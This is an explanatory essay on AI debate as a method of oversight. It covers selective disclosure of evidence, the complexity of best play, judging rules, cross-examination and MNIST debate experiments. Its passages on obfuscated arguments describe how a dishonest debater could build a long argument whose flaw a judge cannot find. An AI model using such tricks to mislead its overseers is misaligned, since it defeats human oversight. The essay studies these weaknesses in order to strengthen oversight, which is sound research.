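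The difficulty depends on the number of turns as well as the number of findings revealed. Suppose each advocate has a single turn to reveal as many findings as the budget allows, and Con chooses after seeing Pro's set. Pro then needs a set that works against every possible reply, and checking each pair of sets requires an inference on the network. Con's reply adds one level of complexity to the one-sided problem. Kwisthout mentions that the maximin a posteriori problem is complete for the resulting class. Each further exchange adds more levels, and when the number of exchanges grows with the network, the only upper limit on the difficulty is PSPACE.

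### Why perfect play needs only polynomial memory

A program can solve the disclosure game by depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before trying another. For each turn on the current line, the program stores the move and the best result found so far. At the end of the line, it calculates the judge's belief, then returns to the last turn and tries the next move, reusing the same memory.

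Computing the judge's belief also needs little memory. The program goes through every combination of values of the network's variables, one at a time, and keeps two running totals. The first is the total probability of the combinations that fit the revealed findings, and the second includes only those in which H is also true. The judge's belief is the second total divided by the first.

With 40 findings and ten turns each, the search has more than 10²⁹ sequences of moves to explore, which could take longer than the age of the universe. However, it stores only twenty moves and twenty intermediate results at any moment. Its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so the disclosure game is in PSPACE for any network and budget.

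### A formula played out on an agenda

The easiest way to show that the game can be as hard as anything in PSPACE is to start with a version in which a fixed agenda sets one issue for each turn. The advocate whose turn it is must reveal one of two findings about that issue.

Any quantified formula with *n* variables and alternating quantifiers can be encoded as a game. For each variable, or issue, the network has a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two instruments that each misreport the bit with probability 1/(4*n*). In the case being argued, one instrument reports 1 and the other reports 0 on every issue. H is true if the hidden bits make φ, the formula without its quantifiers, true. The agenda gives the first issue to Pro, the second to Con, and so on.

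Revealing one of the two reports makes the judge almost certain that the bit has the reported value, so choosing a report amounts to setting the variable. When all *n* turns are over, the probability that every bit matches its revealed report is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{4n}\right)^{n}\;\ge\;1-n\cdot\frac{1}{4n}\;=\;\frac34,$$

and it is strictly greater than 3/4 when there are at least two issues. If the revealed values make φ true, the judge's belief in H therefore ends above 3/4. If they make φ false, it ends below 1/4.

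Pro can push the belief above 1/2 exactly when the quantified formula is true. A fast way to compute best play would therefore also decide any quantified formula quickly, so the agenda game is PSPACE-hard. Depth-first search solves this game in polynomial space too, so it is PSPACE-complete.

The judge's task in this construction is easy, since anyone who sees the revealed reports can tell whether the belief is above or below 1/2 by evaluating φ once. The game is hard only because an advocate must plan for the opponent's replies.

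Suppose the construction has two issues, φ is true when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and each report is wrong with probability 1/8. If the revealed reports differ, H is true when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 49/64 + 1/64, or about 0.78. If they match, the probability of H is about 0.22. Whoever settles the second issue can choose between these outcomes, so the judge's final probability of H is 0.22 if Pro goes first and 0.78 if Con does.

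The proof depends on the rule that neither advocate may pass. If passing were allowed in this example, Pro could pass on the first turn, which would leave the first bit at even odds and keep the judge's belief at 0.5 whatever Con revealed.

The closest published result to this one is a general theorem about adversarial selection games, in which one player tries to build a solution to a problem and the other tries to prevent it, with a separate block of elements for each move. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) proves that these games are PSPACE-complete for at least 26 classic problems, including satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, if the number of rounds can grow with the input. With a fixed number of rounds, the games fall into the lower levels between NP and PSPACE.

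### Hard play can give a poor answer

The outcome of the agenda game depends on a computationally hard question whose answer does not give the judge the full-evidence posterior. If both reports on an issue are revealed, they cancel, and the judge's belief about the bit returns to 0.5. The full-evidence posterior is therefore the share of all settings that make φ true. In the two-issue case, this share is 0.5, but best play leads to 0.22 or 0.78.

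The gap between the judge's final belief and the belief given all the findings can be much larger. Suppose there are ten issues, five for each advocate, and each report is wrong with probability 0.01. H is true if all five of Pro's bits are 1, and Con's issues are irrelevant. Pro reveals the report of 1 on each of its five issues, so the judge's final belief in H is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Given all the findings, each bit would be at even odds and the belief would be 1/32, or about 0.03. The judge's error is 0.92, even though this game takes no planning.

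The agenda caused the whole error by preventing Con from answering on Pro's issues. The error disappears if both advocates can choose freely from all the findings. With five turns each, Pro can still reveal the five reports of 1. Each bit then has a probability of at least 0.5 whatever Con reveals, so the final belief is at least 1/32. Con can reveal the five reports of 0, which keeps each bit's probability to at most 0.5 and the final belief to at most 1/32. The game value is therefore 1/32 whichever advocate starts.

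### Is free choice any easier?

No published proof appears to settle how hard the game is when both advocates choose freely from one shared pool of findings, but there are hardness results for many similar games. In the 1970s, Thomas Schaefer studied a game in which players take turns picking any unset variable in a formula without negations. One player always sets the variable to true and the other always sets it to false. *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) describes Schaefer's proof that this game is PSPACE-complete, and *The Game of Tumbleweed is PSPACE-complete* (2022) adds that allowing passes doesn't change who wins.

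However, a move in Schaefer's game settles a variable permanently. In the disclosure game, the opponent can answer one report with the opposite one, and the naive judge ignores who revealed which. The game in *Complexity of the game connected domination problem* (2024) is closer in this respect, because both players add to a single set of points in a graph. It is also PSPACE-complete, but its players care about how many moves the game lasts.

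Small changes to a game's rules can change its complexity. Burke (2014), in *2^3 Quantified Boolean Formula Games and Their Complexities*, varies where players may move, which values they may choose and their goals. Of the seven games, five are PSPACE-complete and two are in P. Proving the complexity of such games can also be hard. Schaefer left open the complexity of Arc Kayles, in which players take turns removing two connected points from a graph. Bonnet (2026), in *Arc Kayles is PSPACE-complete*, proved it PSPACE-complete half a century later.

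A proof for the disclosure game follows from another of Schaefer's PSPACE-complete games, in which each player owns half of a formula's variables and may set them to either value, in any order. Suppose each player owns *n* variables and Pro wants the formula to be true.

Represent each variable by two components of an instrument, one for "true" and one for "false". There are 4*n* components, and each develops a fault with probability 1/(16*n*). All of them have failed, and each advocate has *n* turns. As before, the judge treats hidden faults as absent with a probability of at least 3/4. Call a variable covered if at least one of its two components is faulty, and let H be true when both of these conditions hold:

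- every variable that belongs to Pro is covered;
- either some variable that belongs to Con is uncovered, or the formula is true for the values that the faults represent.

Each advocate has exactly as many turns as variables of their own, so one who passes, reveals a fault for one of the opponent's variables or reveals both faults for one variable can no longer cover all their own. The opponent then wins by covering their own variables and passing on any remaining turns. Both advocates therefore do best to set each of their own variables once, in any order. This is Schaefer's game, and under best play the judge's belief ends above 1/2 exactly when Pro can win it. So the free-choice game is also PSPACE-complete, even if passing is allowed.

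In this construction each advocate can reveal only a quarter of the findings, so the guarantee for large budgets does not apply.

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases are improbable. On the agenda with ten issues and a noise level of 1/40, all ten pairs of reports conflict about once in 13 trillion cases. It is even less likely that 4*n* rare components all fail at once. The proofs rule out a fast method that works for every network and every set of findings (unless P equals PSPACE), but they don't show that typical disclosure games are hard.

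### Does revealing features reduce the power of debate?

Besides doubting the lamp examples, Shah criticized feature debate because he thought that restricting debaters to revealing features reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to P, if the judge can do only a polynomial amount of computation.

The comparison with PSPACE comes from Irving and colleagues. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P, and one who can check a statement from a single debater can answer questions in NP. An opponent's reply adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. With a polynomial number of turns, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. The proof is short because a quantified formula already has the form of a debate, in which the debaters choose values for the variables and the judge evaluates the formula on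 those values.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent picks out a half with a false count. The first debater then has to divide that half in the same way. After twenty steps the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test. If the debaters could only reveal whether particular numbers were prime, the judge might need a million findings to be sure of the exact count.

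Shah had this kind of loss in mind. In an ordinary debate, one short line of argument can stand for an exponentially large tree of arguments, because each debater could have challenged any other branch. He argued that in feature debate the judge updates only on the evidence presented, so a debate of polynomial length supports only a polynomial amount of computation.

This is too strong as a claim about what best play can decide. In the agenda game, the judge computes very little, but the outcome under best play settles the truth of any quantified formula. Unplayed moves matter there, as in ordinary debate, because each advocate considered them when choosing.

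Shah's remark holds up much better for a judge who wants to know what the evidence supports. When both sides can reveal a screening set, anyone with all the findings could compute the answer using the judge's own method, so a polynomial-time judge gets only answers that are in P. When the game goes beyond P, its value can be far from the full-evidence posterior, as in the examples above. A designer could still use an agenda to evaluate quantified formulas, but the findings would then serve only to set variables, and what they showed about the world would not matter.

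A judge can decide much harder problems with little reading when debaters can make claims and challenge them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a method called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong step. The judge checks only that step. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can do the computation, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. They apply this method to the judge's own computation to show that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input size. The method works only if the first debater can write down a false step, which the disclosure game does not allow.

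Both kinds of debate rely on the debaters to find good moves. Irving and colleagues describe their results as analogies only, because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Real debaters have to approximate best play, as the debaters in Irving and colleagues' hidden-pixel game did with tree search. Debaters in the disclosure game need the same kind of planning when the budget is small, though it doesn't guarantee the right answer, and they need no planning when the budget is full.

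### Choosing observations, arguments and opinions

*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) studies how to choose which variables to observe, such as which temperature sensors to switch on in a building when each reading uses energy. The aim is to become as certain as possible, whatever the readings turn out to be. Choosing the best *k* observations is complete for NP with a PP oracle, even for polytrees, a class of networks in which inference is easy.

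This problem has no opponent. Part of the difficulty comes from not knowing the results in advance, so the value of a set of observations is an average over everything they might show. For twenty yes-or-no tests, that means about a million combinations. Krause and Guestrin show that just evaluating a set can be as hard as counting the variable settings that satisfy a logical formula, even when the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Pro and Con already know the results, so they can solve the same network by sorting. Advocates who had to commission studies before seeing any results would face a problem more like Krause and Guestrin's.

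In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013) consider a game in which two parties take turns putting forward arguments, each a set of rules. They find that choosing which rules to play on the current turn is NP-complete. As in one-sided selection, a party must search for a good set, but it does not have to plan for all the replies that might follow.

Opinion exchange is as hard as the disclosure game, even though nobody behaves strategically. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies a network in which each agent receives a private piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question. In every round, the agents honestly announce which answer they think more likely, then update on their neighbours' announcements. The first update is easy because each announcement reveals one independent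 piece of evidence, and the agent can add up the weights. Later announcements also reflect what the neighbours heard from others, so the agent has to work out which combinations of private evidence could have produced them.

Hązła and colleagues prove that computing the next update is already NP-hard and that computing later ones is PSPACE-hard. Even telling whether the correct belief is close to 0 or close to 1 is PSPACE-hard, so approximation doesn't help. Their proof also starts from quantified formulas, but there the agent who interprets the announcements must solve the hard problem. In the disclosure game the advocates must solve it, because a naive judge takes each finding at face value. A selection-aware judge also has to interpret the advocates' choices of what to reveal. The theorem does not cover that judge, because it assumes honest agents and the advocates are strategic, but it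 shows that inference from other people's announcements can be as hard as planning against an opponent.

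## Can better rules recover what both sides leave out?

Better rules can recover much of what both sides leave out. A judge who knows what an advocate could have revealed can treat a missing finding as evidence. Announcing a decision rule in advance can also make the advocates' choices more informative. If advocates may make claims about the hidden findings and challenge each other's claims, the judge can sometimes learn as much from one reveal as from many.

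### When silence counts as evidence

Suppose Pro has no opponent and holds a single finding, a meter reading, and the judge knows that Pro has it. Depending on the reading, the probability of H is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. All five are equally likely, so the judge starts at 0.5.

If the judge's belief stayed at 0.5 when Pro was silent, Pro would hide the two lowest readings and gain nothing by revealing the middle one, 0.5. A selection-aware judge therefore takes silence to mean 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and lowers the belief to their average, 0.25. But now Pro would rather reveal a reading of 0.5. Silence then means 0 or 0.25, with an average of 0.125, so Pro reveals 0.25 too. That leaves 0 as the only reading Pro hides, so the judge takes silence to mean 0.

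Economists call this unraveling. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, the result requires a sender who can prove any true claim, and it fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove a lack of it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the meter was switched off. Pro then hides readings of 0 and 0.25, and silence leaves the judge at

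$$\frac{0.5\times 0.5+0.1\times 0+0.1\times 0.25}{0.5+0.1+0.1}\approx 0.39 .$$

A reading of 0 now costs Pro much less, because the judge can't distinguish it from a meter that was off.

A tight budget creates the same kind of excuse. An advocate who has run out of turns can't show that the remaining findings are favourable, so the judge can't hold silence about them against the advocate. In general, unraveling can break down when some senders have no message that sets them apart from all the others (*Covert learning and disclosure*, 2023). *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) similarly finds that when disclosure is costly, full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless some senders would do better to be mistaken for the worst type than to bear the cost of disclosing. A budget of N findings works like a cost that is zero for the first N and prohibitive after that.

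A judge who accounts for selection can even end up further from the right answer than a naive judge. Take the earlier example with one finding of weight 2 and ten of weight −0.5, and suppose each weak finding could instead have had a weight of +0.5. Each advocate has one turn, and Con reveals one of the ten weak findings at random. Con would have had at least one finding of weight −0.5 to reveal with probability 0.991 if H were true and more than 0.999 if H were false, so the selection-aware judge learns almost nothing from Con's finding. The judge still gives Pro's strong finding its full weight because there is only one of that kind. The selection-aware judge ends at 0.88 and the naive judge at 0.82, while the full-evidence posterior is 0.05.

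The judge can learn more if the speaker's choice of finding is itself informative. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker has several equally reliable signals but may show only one. Under the best rule, the signals have a fixed order, and the judge takes the choice of a later signal to mean that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. With three signals, each correct with probability 0.8, and even starting odds, the judge's beliefs are as follows.

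| What the speaker shows | What the judge infers | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | signal 1 is favourable | 0.8 |
| Signal 2 | 1 is unfavourable, 2 is favourable | 0.5 |
| Signal 3 | 1 and 2 are unfavourable, 3 is favourable | 0.2 |
| Nothing | all three are unfavourable | 0.02 |

The speaker does best by showing the earliest favourable signal, so the judge's inferences are correct. On average, the judge gives the false answer a probability of 0.27. The average would be 0.33 if the judge treated all favourable signals alike, and 0.17 if the judge could see all three signals.

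Numbering the ten weak findings in the same way would bring the selection-aware judge's estimate back from 0.88 to 0.82. Con would reveal number one, which would count at full weight, but the other nine would still not count. The ordering lets the judge see gaps in an advocate's evidence, but the judge still can't count evidence that the advocate has no turn to show.

### Why one argument answers another

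Glazer and Rubinstein's own model has two debaters and a listener who can process only two arguments. Each of five aspects of a question favours one debater or the other, independently and with equal probability, which makes 32 possible states. The debater favoured by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know the state, but they can't lie, and each can reveal only aspects in their own favour. The listener announces in advance which combinations of arguments will win.

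If the listener heard one argument from each debater and only counted them, the debaters would tie in 30 of the 32 states. Breaking those ties by coin toss would produce 15 mistakes on average. Glazer and Rubinstein show how much better the listener can do.

| Format | Winning condition | Mistakes in 32 states |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | shows any two aspects | 10 |
| One speaker | shows two consecutive aspects | 5 |
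| One speaker | shows two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both speak simultaneously | best possible rule | 5 |
| One speaks, the other replies | best possible rule | 3 |

The third rule works because anyone with three favourable aspects must have two in the same group. Its four mistakes occur when the speaker's only favourable aspects are a winning pair. In the simultaneous format, one rule that achieves the minimum number of mistakes places the aspects in a circle and lets the first debater win unless the second names an aspect next to the one the first debater named. Under this rule, each debater wins half the time in each of ten states, which Glazer and Rubinstein count as five mistakes.

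The best rule for a debate with a reply specifies which answers defeat each opening.

| First debater shows | Second debater wins only by showing | Opening is unanswerable if the first debater holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The first debater can win if an aspect and every aspect that could answer it favour the first debater. This rule gives the wrong result when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, favour the first debater, who then wins without a majority. It also gives the wrong result when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour the first debater, who then loses because the second debater can answer all three.

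Aspects 1 and 3 are equally informative and independent of each other, yet an advocate who opens with either one defeats an opponent who replies with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one such pair.

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein work out what a reply reveals about the replies the debater didn't make. If the second debater answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the listener can conclude that aspect 2 favours the first debater, since the second debater would otherwise have won by showing it. That leaves four possibilities for aspects 4 and 5, and in three of them most aspects favour the first debater. If the second debater does answer with aspect 2, most aspects favour the first debater in only one of the five remaining states. The listener therefore has no reason to abandon the announced rule after hearing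 the arguments.

People seem to draw similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose Manila as the best reply, and no more than 21% chose any other city. In a debate over which television channel was better, 69% of 58 students would answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday rather than one about Thursday. Skipping Wednesday suggests that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

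The gain depends on choosing the right rule, and simple rules can do much worse. Suppose the five cities are Bangkok, Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, and the rule can mention only whether a city is in the Far East. The best debate with a reply then makes seven mistakes, while a single speaker who must show two cities from the same group (Far East or not) produces only four. A listener who announces no rule may also make seven mistakes, because in another natural equilibrium each debater shows the next favourable aspect on the list.

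Letting debaters reveal aspects that count against them removes all the mistakes and still takes only two reveals. With the aspects arranged in a circle, the first debater either shows a favourable aspect and bets that the next two are favourable, or concedes an unfavourable one and bets that the aspect before it and the two after it are favourable. The second debater wins by showing that one of the aspects in the bet is unfavourable. The first debater can make a safe bet if, and only if, at least three aspects are favourable to them.

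### Measuring how much each side could have shown

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider a larger problem of this kind. Two economists disagree about whether past increases in the minimum wage usually raised or lowered productivity, and a politician wants to know who is right. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Each economist submits four supporting examples, which the politician checks. Both can always find four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone who has more.

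The economist with 32 examples has 35,960 ways to choose four of them, compared with 70 for the other economist. The politician can exploit this by imposing an irrelevant requirement. For example, preferring countries with seven letters in their names would favour the economist with more examples to search.

A random ranking does this systematically. The politician publishes a random ranking of every set of four examples that either economist might submit, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. Each economist simply submits their highest-ranked available set. The best of the 36,030 available sets is equally likely to be any of them, so the wrong economist wins with probability

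$$\frac{70}{35{,}960+70}\approx 0.2\%.$$

The economists don't need to know anything about each other's evidence. Asking for more examples makes the rule more accurate, because the number of possible sets grows faster for the economist who has more examples.

| Examples from each economist | Sets available to the right side | Sets available to the wrong side | Chance that the wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
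| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

The ranks also help to recover how much each side has left out. Suppose the politician gives each set a random score between 0 and 1 instead of a rank. An economist with *n* sets to choose from will typically have a best score of about 1 − 1/*n*, so the score gives a rough estimate of *n*. If the two best scores are *u* and *v*, the odds that the first economist has the 32 examples are

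$$\left(\frac{u}{v}\right)^{35{,}960-70}.$$

These odds favour whoever has the higher score, so a politician who had made no commitment would still want to follow the rule.

Heckett and Conitzer reduce the error to at most 0.0035% with a second rule. The politician highlights each possible submission at random with a probability of about 0.45%, and a highlighted submission beats one that isn't. For every pair of highlighted submissions, one from each economist, a coin tossed in advance decides which would win. The economist with 32 examples has about 162 highlighted submissions on average, while the other averages about 0.3 and usually has none. Even if the wrong side has three highlighted submissions, each of the right side's has a one-in-eight chance of beating all three. The probability that none of the 162 does so is less than one in a billion.

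To use this rule, the right side must know which highlighted sets the opponent has, so that it can pick one that beats them all. Pro and Con would know this. Without this knowledge, the large improvement over random ranking isn't always possible. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which the right side has *m* options, the wrong side has *n* of them chosen at random, and no rule can reduce the error below *n*/(2*m*). The wrong side picks an option as if it had all *m*, and plays that option if it has it.

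Finding a rule that never makes a mistake is much harder than finding one that rarely does. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed rule is easy, because the best play in each scenario is the solution to a linear program. To show hardness, they turn a Boolean formula into a debate. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its variables to have a particular value.

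Each variable has a scenario that the first agent should win by announcing the variable's value. Each clause has a scenario that the second agent should win by naming a variable in it, while the first agent can announce only values that don't satisfy the clause. An error-free rule must pick a winning value for each variable and a winning variable for each clause. These choices conflict unless the value picked for the clause's winning variable satisfies the clause. An error-free rule therefore exists exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

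The problem is as large as the full list of scenarios and possible submissions. In the economists' case, a complete table of outcomes would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. A random rule avoids the search for a perfect one, but somebody still has to generate the ranks, and the economists have to search them.

Both rules measure how many options each side has, not how strong its evidence is. In the eleven-finding example with one turn each, Con should win, and under random ranking it would do so with probability 10/11. But if Pro's strong finding had a weight of 6 instead of 2, it would outweigh the other ten together, and Pro should win. Con would still win with probability 10/11. The politician can rely on the number of examples only because each one has equal weight.

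### Claims that an opponent can challenge

Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect problem becomes easy if debaters can make claims before proving them. The first debater lists three aspects that it claims favour its side, and the second wins by showing that one of them doesn't. This procedure makes no mistakes and needs at most one reveal. Because both debaters know the state, if the second doesn't refute the list, that is evidence that the list is true.

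Challenges can also settle a dispute about a total weight, using the same halving method that Irving and colleagues used for counting primes. Suppose Pro claims that the eleven weights add up to −1, when the true total is −3. At each step, Pro divides the disputed findings into two groups and states a total for each, and Con picks a group whose stated total is false.

| Findings in dispute | Pro's total | True total |
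|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 to 6 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

After four divisions, the dispute is about one finding. Con reveals it, and the judge sees that Pro's figure was wrong. Eleven findings never require more than four divisions, whereas in the disclosure game each advocate needed ten turns to bring the judge to the right answer.

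Refuting Pro's total doesn't prove that Con's is right, so Con must be ready to defend a total in the same way. An advocate who claims the true total can defend it against every challenge by stating the true total for each group. Each advocate can therefore protect the full-evidence posterior of 0.05 by telling the truth, if the judge penalises refuted claims heavily enough.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) uses a similar principle for a referee who can query a source of data only sparingly. Two provers answer the referee's queries in place of the source. When they first disagree, the referee queries the source itself, learns which prover lied and relies on the other from then on. One such query is enough, however many answers the referee needs, as long as one prover is honest.

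Halving also works for the toggling lamp, where revealing four of the five switches gave the judge no information. If Pro says that an odd number of switches are up and Con denies it, the switches are split into two groups, and Pro says whether the number up in each group is odd or even. Con must then dispute one of these statements. They keep dividing the disputed group until they disagree about a single switch, which takes at most three divisions, and revealing that switch settles the matter. With a million switches, they would need twenty divisions but still only one reveal.

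### When each step depends on the earlier ones

Dependent findings have no fixed weights, but their effects still add up if the advocates take them in a fixed order. The weight of the *i*th finding is then

$$w_i=\log\frac{P(e_i\mid H,\,e_1,\ldots,e_{i-1})}{P(e_i\mid \text{not }H,\,e_1,\ldots,e_{i-1})} .$$

Halving can narrow a dispute to one of these weights, but revealing the corresponding finding no longer settles the dispute. To check the eleventh weight, the judge may need to know the first ten findings and calculate how they affect it. For example, if the toggling lamp's switches are rarely up, another raised switch favours H when the number already known to be up is even and counts against H when it is odd.

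Disputes over long computer programs raise the same problem, since each step depends on everything the program has done before. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) solves it with hashes, short fingerprints of the machine's entire state. A binary search finds a step where the two parties agree on the fingerprint beforehand but disagree afterward. Because they agree on the starting fingerprint, the referee can rerun that one step without the earlier history, using only a short record of the memory the step reads and writes.

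In the disclosure game, values that both advocates accept could play a similar role. If they agree on the first ten values, the judge can check the eleventh weight without asking for proof of those ten, because an advocate harmed by a false value would have disputed it. But the judge still has to do the calculation, which can be very hard in a large network.

Cross-examination helps here because each step the first debater writes out depends on only two earlier values, so the judge can check the disputed step without following the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that this is close to the best possible. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each based on what it has already read, can reach fewer than 2^*q* places in the debate and its input. If the answer depends on more inputs than that, there is some input that could change the answer but that the judge can never read. For the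 parity of a million switches, the judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits, while cross-examination needs about 23. Letting the judge choose at random and accept a one-in-three chance of error would save at most about three bits.

These figures count only what the judge reads. The debater may have to write down a million intermediate results, and the opponent must find the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open how much more the judge would have to read if the debaters' power were limited.

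### Flaws that nobody can locate

In practice, the opponent may be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano report this problem in *Debate update*, where they tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps were wrong but neither debater knew which. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

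Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with a number that is known to be composite but is too large to factor. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false, but can't reliably say which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work on a judge, because the argument looks so different from an honest proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

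A construction from logic shows how small the chance of finding the flaw can become. To defend a false claim F, choose an unrelated statement A that is true with probability 0.5, as far as either debater can tell. Then make two claims:

- A is true;
- if A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F, which is false, so they can't both be true. If A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is. The debater can defend each claim the same way, with a new statement in place of A, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, so a judge who checks one at random will almost always find nothing wrong.

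Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano describe a partly expanded honest argument that already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between near certainty and 96%, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano found a rule that handles one part of the problem. An honest debater who knows that two claims can't both be true, but thinks either could be false, would understate the conflict by giving each a probability of 50%. Under their rule, the debater gives the second claim's probability assuming that the first is true, so the honest debater can give 50% to the first and 0% to the second. The rule exposes the contradiction between two claims, but it doesn't help when the dispute moves to one branch of a long argument and nobody knows whether that branch contains the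 flaw.

Obfuscation arises from limits on computation, so giving both advocates all the findings doesn't prevent it. With independent weights or parity, an advocate who knows every finding can find a false total by simple arithmetic. But when a probability is calculated from a large network, even that advocate may be unable to tell which intermediate result is wrong.

Li and colleagues require arguments that hold up despite a few errors, so the flaw doesn't have to be located. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. The challenger can win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of them at random, using probabilities from the sensitivity calculation. The debate then continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

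The earlier lamp, which is lit if at least 50 of its 99 switches are closed, shows the advantage of the new rules over selective disclosure. Selective disclosure left the judge's probability that the lamp was lit at 0.5, even with 33 turns for each side. Under the new rules, Pro names the 66 closed switches. If the lamp were really off, at least 17 of those 66 claims would be false, so ten random checks would expose a false claim about 95% of the time. If Pro could claim only 50 closed switches, one error would overturn the conclusion, and the challenger could reject the argument as too sensitive.

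If every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the argument has *d* levels, one run of the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so 300 runs catch a false answer about 99% of the time. If each step had 99 smaller claims, a complete check of the three-level argument would cover 970,299 final claims. An honest debater can always defend a correct answer if a sufficiently robust argument exists and the debater can work out whether the smaller claims are true.

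Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. In the logical construction, both claims at each step must be true, so the sensitivity is 2. With ten levels, the chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 1,024, no better than picking one of the 1,024 final claims at random. The judge can refuse such fragile arguments, but would then have to refuse honest ones that need every step to be correct too.

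## What do experiments with AI debaters show about selective evidence?

The hidden-pixel game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 closely resembles the disclosure game. They used pictures because language models were still too weak to debate well in words.

### True pixels of a hidden digit

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Two players see an image that is hidden from the judge. One argues for the digit it shows and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four pixels, or six in a longer version. They cannot misreport a pixel and may reveal only pixels that contain part of the digit, so a player who would rather pass has to pick an uninformative one.

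Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, beforehand to recognise digits from four or six pixels picked at random, so it is a naive judge. They kept it fixed during play because training it together with the players would have required the right answers, which debate is meant to do without.

The players are search programs that need no training. Before each move, a program tries 10,000 continuations of the game, checks how the judge would respond at the end of each, and plays the pixel it has tried most often. The programs have full access to the judge, so they come closer to best play than trained debaters probably would.

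Irving and colleagues tested two rules for the liar. Under the first, the liar wins if the judge ranks any wrong digit highest of the ten, so the liar can hint at an 8 and switch to a 3 once the honest player rules out the 8. Under the second, the liar commits to one false digit at the start, and the judge only compares that digit with the true one. The program plays a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest player gets credit for an image only by winning all nine. The table gives the percentage of images on which the honest player wins, next to the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

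| Pixels in total | Who starts | Random pixels | Liar may switch | Liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | – | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | liar | – | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | average | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | honest player | – | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | liar | – | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | average | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six chosen ones, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Only about half of the six-pixel gain comes from letting opponents choose the pixels. When the liar may switch digits, the judge has the same task as with random pixels, picking the right digit out of ten, and its accuracy rises by 15 points. The other 14.5 points come from committing the liar to one digit, which lets the honest player concentrate on one rival at a time. With four pixels, selection accounts for 11.5 points and commitment for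 25.5. If the liar may switch and the honest player has to start, accuracy with four chosen pixels is 51.0%, barely above the 48.2% with random ones.

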